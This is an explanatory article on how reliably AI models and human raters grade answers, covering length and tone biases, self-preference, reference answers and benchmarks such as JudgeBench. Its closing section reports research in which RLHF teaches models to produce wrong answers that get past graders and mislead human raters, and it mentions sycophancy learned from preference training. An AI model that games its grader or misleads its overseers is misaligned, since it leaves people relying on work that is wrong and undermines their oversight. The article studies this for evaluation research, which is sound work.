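| Change to the correct answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
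| Half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

Crowdworkers penalised a short answer more than one with several major errors, including advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Experts penalised major errors most. The two models also penalised major errors, but penalised bad grammar slightly more.

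The models look far more sensitive to length than people do, but people called more ties, and crowdworkers' verdicts were close to even on everything. Comparing rows within a column is fairer, and there length swayed the crowdworkers more than any other feature, but swayed the experts and both models less than major errors did. The experts judged few comparisons, so their smaller differences may be due to chance.

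The models' instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, so preferring the longer answer was partly reasonable. But GPT-4 sometimes identified major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one, giving the errors too little weight.

As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall (1206 to 1096), but it reversed that order when asked only about accuracy (993 to 1158). Crowdworkers didn't improve, rating short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955.

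People seem to have trouble judging one quality of an answer separately from another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an off-topic answer can still be accurate.

### Length and formatting in newer models

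In Wu and Aji's study, both people and models favoured longer answers. Hosking and colleagues found that people also preferred longer answers, but only up to a point, after which the answers became repetitive and their ratings fell.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* and Norman and colleagues report conflicting results on length bias in recent model graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) offers the partial explanation that the bias varies between model families. A correction fitted to one company's grader may therefore not suit another's.

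The bias toward length may have reversed in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to rewrite solutions to school maths problems at two to three times the length, then tested whether reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 50% when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). A developer who assumes that every grader favours longer answers could therefore adjust for length in the wrong direction.

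People and models may also perceive length differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and models rated how verbose various answers were. The models' ratings correlated with the answers' actual length at 0.87, and people's at 0.44. This suggests that people's sense of wordiness depends on more than length, though the ratings don't show which answers anyone preferred.

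Formatting can also matter a great deal. *Judging the Judges* reports style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and warns that these could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the code that produces headings and bullet points. Zhang and colleagues found that formatting was a common cause of split votes among people. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

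### A worked correction: length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a model grader compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, and the score is the model's win rate. Developers could raise this score just by making their models write longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tries to remove that advantage by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

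*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods, summarises how this works. A logistic regression predicts the grader's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

log odds of a win = model effect + instruction effect + c × extra length

Suppose that on a typical instruction the first two terms add up to 0.1, and each extra 100 words adds 0.4. If the model writes 100 words more than the baseline, its log odds are 0.5, which is a win rate of about 62%. To correct for length, the benchmark keeps the first two terms and sets the extra length to zero. The log odds fall to 0.1 and the win rate to about 52%. The benchmark then averages the corrected win rates over all instructions to get the length-controlled score.

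*RainbowPO* reports that the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when AlpacaEval was corrected for answer length. The correction brought the model grader closer to people even though people also like long answers, presumably because the grader had been giving length more weight than they did.

The main objection to the length correction is that extra length sometimes makes an answer better. The regression can show that longer answers win more often, but not why. If the warm answer about the Berlin Wall wins because the parent enjoyed the story of the press conference, the correction still attributes part of that win to length.

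Correcting win rates for length doesn't fully prevent gaming either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length that one small model was told to aim for, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Either the correction missed some of the grader's bias, or the answers were better at some lengths than at others. The paper argues that the right length is undefined for many requests, and that test prompts should preferably state a limit. That works for a benchmark, but most users don't state a limit. A sensible compromise is to report both the raw and corrected win rates, and to read some of the long answers if the two rates differ a lot.

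### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of tone. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked each answer for errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves.

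| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, per crowdworkers | Factual errors, per researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in less than a third as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, but the researchers found errors in twice as many. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

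The researchers' figures come from 60 or fewer answers per tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, so the researchers' figures would have to be badly wrong for the pattern to disappear.

Overall quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. This could mean that people reward confidence, or that good answers tend to sound confident. Having people check for specific errors before giving an overall score may help, since their scores then reflected those errors more closely.

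The closest comparison for recent model graders comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, where sentiment, the emotional tone of an answer, affected the 2026 models. The effect depended heavily on the question. Some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict and others changed almost none, so a test with few questions could easily miss the bias or exaggerate it.

### Cited authorities and other people's opinions

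The 2026 models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* were also swayed by cited authority. People can be too, as Anthropic found when its crowdworkers preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In both cases, the grader treats a citation as evidence without opening it. A note about what the majority thinks had less effect and did not bias any of the 2026 models.

The effect of agreeing with the user's opinion is harder to test in the same way on people and models, because people bring their own beliefs to the task. Feng and colleagues warn that people may favour answers that confirm their false beliefs. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that training models on people's preferences can make them more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness.

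Showing a model grader an opinion can have a large effect on its scores. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Three models scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported a system's decision. When the researchers reversed the stated decision but left the evidence unchanged, scores moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of cases, and the shifts were larger for stronger models.

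Much of that movement in the scores could be appropriate, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out. If a system correctly says that two entries match, a good grader should give a high score, and a low one when the stated decision changes to "no match". The scores also moved in both directions. Better evidence of a problem comes from how well the scores separated correct decisions from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, graders that could see the decision scored between 0.12 and 0.87. With one of the systems, on databases with distinctive names, the same models scored 0.98 to 1.00 when they decided for themselves without seeing it.

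The comparison isn't exact because the two tasks differ, but it fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 graded maths better when it had solved the problem before seeing anyone else's answer. When a user has stated a view on a question, a developer could similarly have the grader work out its own answer first. This helps less with flattery, where there is often no correct answer.

### Do models favour their own answers?

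Developers often use a model to grade its own answers or those of a closely related model. The nearest human equivalent might be a contractor who rates a model after writing some of its training examples.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then chose between two summaries without being told the source of either. Each model favoured its own. If GPT-4 prefers its summaries to GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's, at least one of them is grading inaccurately.

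The researchers then tested whether models that recognise their own summaries also favour them. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to over 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fit the same trend. When the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but not clearly on the other.

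This is suggestive, but a model could also prefer its own style without recognising it as its own, since the same training shaped both its writing and its grading. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Later studies have tried to separate favouritism from quality in four ways.

#### Questions with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested self-preference on maths, factual and programming questions where exactly one of two answers was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer in maths, that answer was right about 97% of the time, so most of its apparent self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

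That second figure is less damning than it sounds, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to grade the answers badly, whoever wrote them. If it answers that the Wall stood for 38 years, it will prefer an answer that says the same.

#### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculate:

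excess self-preference = P(grader chooses its own wrong answer) − P(grader chooses another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers about 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a difference of 23 points. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after subtracting the rate at which models chose other models' wrong answers.

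Roytburg and colleagues also reran Panickssery and colleagues' summary test, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. On one set of articles, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time, so by this measure it favored its own summaries less than those of other models.

The swap might fail if the two wrong answers were wrong in different ways, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, and got consistent results. Some bias remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. They found that reasoning before the verdict helped only inconsistently, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference.

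#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of 10. They counted how often each of 20 models chose its own answer whichever order the two answers appeared in. From this they subtracted how often the model chose an arbitrarily designated answer when both came from other models.

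Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

The subtraction probably does not remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The designated answer is arbitrary, so a preference for long answers will help it about as often as hurt it and will barely affect the baseline. A model that writes briefly but scores detailed answers higher would then look biased against itself. Whether answers count as "equal quality" also depends on the two scoring models, though human experts' groupings of similar answers matched the models' groupings on about 80% of deliberately close cases.

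#### Nothing written to recognise

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and then all ten scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

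The researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and for how harshly each model graded, and after excluding two models that gave almost everything similar scores. Including those two models raised the average to 0.18 points.

The graders were then told who had supposedly made each selection. The label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.4 points compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true, and all ten models showed the effect. Telling a grader that it is looking at its own work therefore introduces avoidable bias. Because the task involved no prose, the result can't rule out that models also favour their own writing.

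Some models do seem to favour their own answers, but by much less than simple win rates suggest. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade a test on which GPT-5 Thinking came top. This is still a reason to check the result with another grader, but it is not strong evidence that the result is wrong.

### Google's advice on auditing a model grader

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three recommendations that Google published in October 2026 for organisations that use model graders. The first is to have the grader score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary, since large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second is to compare the grader with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa. The third is to use several graders, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two models score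 the same output and checking for disagreements.

The studies above support giving each grader a single criterion. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 ranked answers by accuracy better when it was given only one criterion. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having models compare answers on five qualities separately and take the majority result.

The other steps can miss a consistent bias that people or other models share. In Wu and Aji's study, for example, GPT-4 and Claude 1 both favoured longer answers. To find out whether tone matters, a developer still has to change the tone and see whether the ratings change.

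### The biases nobody thought to test

Researchers have to suspect that a feature sways graders before they can test it by changing it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) collected 75,766 verdicts to test new kinds of grader, but checked the graders only for nine biases from an existing list, including length, position, sentiment and authority. A grader could pass all nine tests and still have a bias the paper didn't test for.

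*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that model graders' ratings of how other models behaved tended to match what those models reported about themselves, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the match.

Feng and colleagues tested graders for contradictory preferences, which doesn't require naming a bias in advance. They found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. But this test would miss a grader that always chose the more confident answer, because its preferences would be consistent.

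## How often each grader is right when the answer is known

A question with a known answer would expose a grader that favours the more confident answer, because that answer is sometimes wrong. It can also expose mistakes by human raters. In an agreement study, a model grader loses a mark for spotting an error that the raters missed, such as the "38 years" in the Berlin Wall pair. When the answer is known, the raters lose the mark instead. However, such tests only cover questions that someone can settle, such as maths problems and exam questions, and a good score on these doesn't show that a grader can judge tone or tact.

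### Passing good answers and failing bad ones

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, which a single accuracy figure combines. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose that, of 200 answers, 180 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Lenient grader | Grader that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 174 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
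| Bad answers failed | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 100% |
| Specificity | 25% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 90% |

The second grader is more accurate even though it doesn't assess the answers. The first would rate 94.5% of the answers as good, when 90% actually are.

Models can be lenient graders. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

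Majority voting didn't fix this, because most of the graders were lenient. A majority of the 14 graders caught only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects feedback if any four graders object. This caught 30.9%. Its estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. A regression that used human labels to estimate each grader's two error rates reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

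The veto is much better at estimating a model's overall quality than at finding bad feedback. It still passes 69% of invalid feedback, which raises the pass rate by about 5 points, and fails 4.5% of valid feedback, which lowers it by about 4. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated pass rate is close to the true one. The veto is therefore fine for comparing models, but not for deciding which feedback to show to students.

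A model grader can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, the grader passed only about 85% of the answers that people marked correct, and failed about 97% of those they marked incorrect. It tended to reject answers that fitted the facts but were too vague. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on the task at hand, and can't assume that the grader will make the usual error of being too lenient.

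### JudgeBench, from coin-flipping to 95%

The experts' labels in the feedback study could be wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built the pairs in *JudgeBench* in three steps so that the right verdict wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion.

1. They collected hard questions with known answers, including college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program checked the answers. A second model checked them too, so that the researchers could discard answers that the program had rejected only for their formatting.
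3. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both answers in a pair, a grader can't get far by recognising a better model's style.

Each grader saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as wrong. A grader that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so the 50% random baseline that Tan and colleagues use is too high. A grader that always chose the first answer would score zero. A score of 35%, which several graders got, can therefore reflect position bias as much as poor reasoning.

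When the benchmark was released, GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% when told to work out its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 81%. By spring 2026, the two best graders that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were right on over 95% of pairs, while the weakest was right on about 65%. Their test was somewhat easier because it used a single verdict per pair. GPT-4o scored 67% on it, so the best graders have still clearly improved a great deal.

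### Graders accept what they can't check

Tan and colleagues found that models graded the pairs about as accurately as they answered the questions themselves, although checking an answer might seem easier than producing one. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and graded 57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The two scores differed more within subjects. In maths, GPT-4o scored 75% on grading and 59% on solving, while in code it scored 60% on grading and 74% on solving.

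Those are averages, so they don't show whether a grader fails on the questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, experts marked the answers, and five of the models then acted as graders. The researchers therefore knew whether each grader had answered each question correctly itself.

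The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by kappa, when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o couldn't answer the question, it had little to check a plausible answer against. Comparing the candidates with its own wrong answer made its grading worse. Having a grader solve the problem first, as Zheng and colleagues did for maths, therefore helps only when the grader solves it correctly. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

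Graders tend to give generous scores when they can't check an answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when models scored single answers without a reference, the scores clustered near the top of the scale because most answers look good on their own.

Adding more graders helps little if they all make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 health items on which one specialised grader had been wrong. Three general-purpose models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice as often as if their mistakes were independent. The three models' combined verdict did not beat the most accurate single grader on any of the datasets, though picking the best grader after seeing the results gives that grader an advantage.

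GPT-4o is an old model, and a 2026 grader could probably answer many of the finance questions it got wrong. But developers also test newer models on harder questions, so developers may still need grading most on questions the grader can't reliably answer.

### When a reference answer helps, and when it hurts

Giving a grader the correct answer can make it more accurate. With an expert's answer to compare against, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o without one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested simpler marking, a model given the question, the candidate's answer and the reference answer matched human labels 97.5% of the time.

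But the reference has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly and compared five kinds of reference across all their graders.

| Reference | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

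An unrelated reference did not make grading worse, but a subtly wrong one led graders to mark correct answers as wrong. The checked GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as references as the experts' own. This is useful because writing and verifying each finance question and its answer took about an hour, and checking a model's draft should usually be quicker.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that graders often fail to follow the reference they are given when it contradicts the answer they would otherwise accept. The study replaced the real references with false ones, so ignoring them was arguably sensible in some cases. Krumdick and colleagues saw a grader identify its reference as wrong, overrule it and grade the answer correctly. Overruling the reference would be harmful if the reference were right and the grader mistaken.

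References have more mixed effects when a task has several good solutions. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had five models plan how to use software tools for 3,808 business tasks, such as looking up a contract and then notifying a manager. A program compared each plan with a verified one and scored it from 0 to 1 on four criteria, including whether it used the right tools in the right order. Six graders, from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4, scored the same plans as 0, 0.5 or 1. Verma and colleagues report that on hard tasks, when the graders were given no reference, all six had 77% to 82% agreement with the program, regardless of size.

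That figure measures how close the grader's scores were to the program's, not how often the grader was right. A grader that gives 0.5 when the program gives 1 still gets half credit, and random grading would score 50% on average. The range also doesn't fit two of the planning models. The match was 69% to 73% for SmolLM3-3B, the weakest, and 83% to 85% for Llama 3.3 70B. So the result depended more on which model wrote the plans than on which model graded them.

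Lenience may explain part of this. When graders had no reference, the prompt set full marks as the default, and a grader that gave every plan full marks would match the program only on the good plans. Changing the default to half marks raised the match by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest planning models, but by at most 1 point for the other three, so the prompt evidently wasn't the main problem for those three.

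Showing the graders the verified plan helped some of them, including QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. On average it lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although on hard tasks it helped GPT-5.4 with four of the five planning models. Verma and colleagues think these two graders followed the exact order of steps too closely and penalised plans that did the same job differently, but their follow-up test makes this doubtful. When they gave Gemini a plan from an unrelated task, it agreed with the program exactly as often on medium and hard tasks as it had with the right plan. If Gemini had been following the reference closely, the wrong plan should have lowered agreement much more than the right one did.

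### What else the grader needs to see

A grader can also use evidence other than a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved a passage with a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that its passages didn't contain enough information to answer. A grader given only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. When also given the passages, it detected the mistake.

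Kumar and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They had three graders check whether text was faithful to a source, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often the graders flagged faulty text and how often they left sound text alone. Chance is 50%. The graders scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of grader, although the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, using only the most relevant 11% of the source caught almost as many errors as using all of it.

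For news summaries, a reference summary was a poor substitute for the source article. Given a correct reference summary but not the article, a grader scored 55%, no better than with neither. Giving the grader the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the grader may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. References helped on questions with a single right answer.

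For the Berlin Wall question, this suggests replacing the bare date with a short encyclopedia passage that also says when the Wall went up.

A grader that lacks the right evidence can also make a system worse if the system acts on its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a grader that hadn't seen the user's instructions. The answers had met 84% of the instructions' requirements before revision, but met only 70% afterward. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%.

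### How accurate are people?

Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers can't reliably check difficult answers under time pressure, which is part of their case for using questions with known answers. The claim is plausible, but they didn't have people grade the pairs, so there is no human score to compare with the 95% that the best models now reach. Wu and Aji's study gives the claim some indirect support, since their crowdworkers penalised major factual errors much less than experts did.

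Experts with time and good materials also disagree. Krumdick and colleagues' finance professionals had the worked solution and could look things up, yet all three annotators gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or mostly weren't sure, so the kappas above leave out the cases that people found hardest. Strict instructions may have added to the disagreement, because a single wrong detail made a whole answer wrong, and a rater who overlooked it would reach the opposite verdict.

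Official answers can help human graders as much as they help models. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers checked answers to legal questions against official ones and could consult the relevant laws. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 and considered their grading reliable even without specialist legal training.

Experts can differ much more when they have no agreed standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, while three model graders gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave the 1 objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law. GPT-5.4 Pro identified the same omission but still called the reasoning sound. This is only one answer, but if the strict examiner was right about the law, all three models' scores were far too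 high.

On other specialist work, people have often come out ahead.

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a model's marks for answers to a Polish exam in procurement law differed substantially from those of the examining committee.
- In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model grader consistently rated other models' financial work higher than experts did. A detailed rubric raised its correlation with the experts from 0.20 to 0.62 but didn't remove the overrating.
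- On one set of essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, human raters gave exactly the reference score 51% of the time, and the best of the compared models 30%.

These results favour people partly because of how the correct answers were set. When an expert's verdict is the reference label, another expert with similar training has an advantage over a model, even if the first expert was wrong.

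### Experts and a model grade the same business advice

The human grading in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) was unusually careful. Forty-seven specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work, and each question had a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts graded six models' answers to each question without knowing which model had written which. This took about five hours per question. The answers averaged 7,500 words, so reading all six at an ordinary pace would take about three of those hours, leaving even these experts little time to check each claim.

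DeepSeek V4 Pro then graded the same answers with the same rubric and checklists.

| Model graded | Rubric score (1–5), experts | Rubric score, DeepSeek | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
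| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The experts and DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same order. But DeepSeek's rubric scores were more spread out, with higher marks for the best models and lower marks for the worst, and it credited every model with less of the checklist. A company choosing between these models would therefore make the same choice with either grader, but one deciding whether Mistral Large was good enough to use would get a harsher assessment from DeepSeek.

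On individual questions, DeepSeek's ranking of the answers was closer to an expert's than two experts' rankings were to each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.47 to 0.51 between DeepSeek and individual experts, and 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. It seems likely that DeepSeek's verdicts were less noisy than a single expert's. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the result as an artefact of DeepSeek's more spread-out scores, but this is hard to accept because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. Fewer tied scores might account for a little of the difference.

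The researchers' conclusion that human evaluation is unmatched on such tasks goes further than their data supports, because it assumes the experts were right wherever they disagreed with DeepSeek. Open-ended business advice has no answer key to confirm this. The researchers also tested only one model grader, as they acknowledge, so the harsher checklist marks could be specific to DeepSeek.

### People helped by model critiques

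If people and models make different mistakes, combining them might work better than choosing between them. OpenAI tried this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which used RLHF to train models called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless".

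The critics' weakness was that they reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught more bugs than a person working alone and about as many as the critic alone. Their only advantage over the critic was that they raised fewer false alarms.

This is a promising division of labour, but McAleese and colleagues relied on people to judge which bugs were real, so a bug that everyone overlooked wasn't counted as a miss. The critics of 2024 were also much weaker than current models. A better critic raises fewer false alarms for a person to remove, but it may also be harder to contradict when it is wrong.

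*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* warns that people asked to correct a model's verdicts can end up approving them without proper checking. It recommends that people take the lead in listing the key facts an answer should contain, and that a model help match those facts to the answers.

Zheng and colleagues' results don't show whether GPT-4's reasoning informed their raters or merely persuaded them. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers by showing raters a mixture of correct and incorrect critiques and counting how often each kind changes a verdict. With the Berlin Wall pair, for example, a rater should change their vote after reading the correct critique that the Wall stood for 28 years, but not after reading the incorrect one that it came down in 1990.

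## What happens when the graded model has been trained to please the grader

Tests with known answers measure only how well a grader handles the answers in the test. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers in JudgeBench, for example, but nobody had trained it to get wrong answers past the graders. RLHF comes close to training a model to do that, since it makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well because the grader made a mistake.

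Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, and a grader passes 54 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Training rewards all 62. The model can get more reward by learning to solve more questions, but on those it can't learn to solve, it can get more only by writing wrong answers that resemble the 8 that passed. If 24 wrong answers pass after training, the pass rate has risen from 62% to 78%, but the model still gets only 60 questions right. The grader's specificity has dropped from 80% to 40%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

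The grader in this example could be a reward model, a prompted model or a person. For the Berlin Wall question, a grader that rewards vivid history without doing the subtraction will encourage more vivid history and more unchecked dates and durations.

### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a working program. Human approval is how people with limited time judge the answer. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human approval, usually a reward model, because having people score every answer during training would cost too much. RLHF raises the training reward directly, and the researchers asked whether human approval rises with it even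 when correctness doesn't.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters read passages averaging 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, then chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with a general one, built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The training reward required passing only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

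For the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups judged answers the model gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had written each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

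| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
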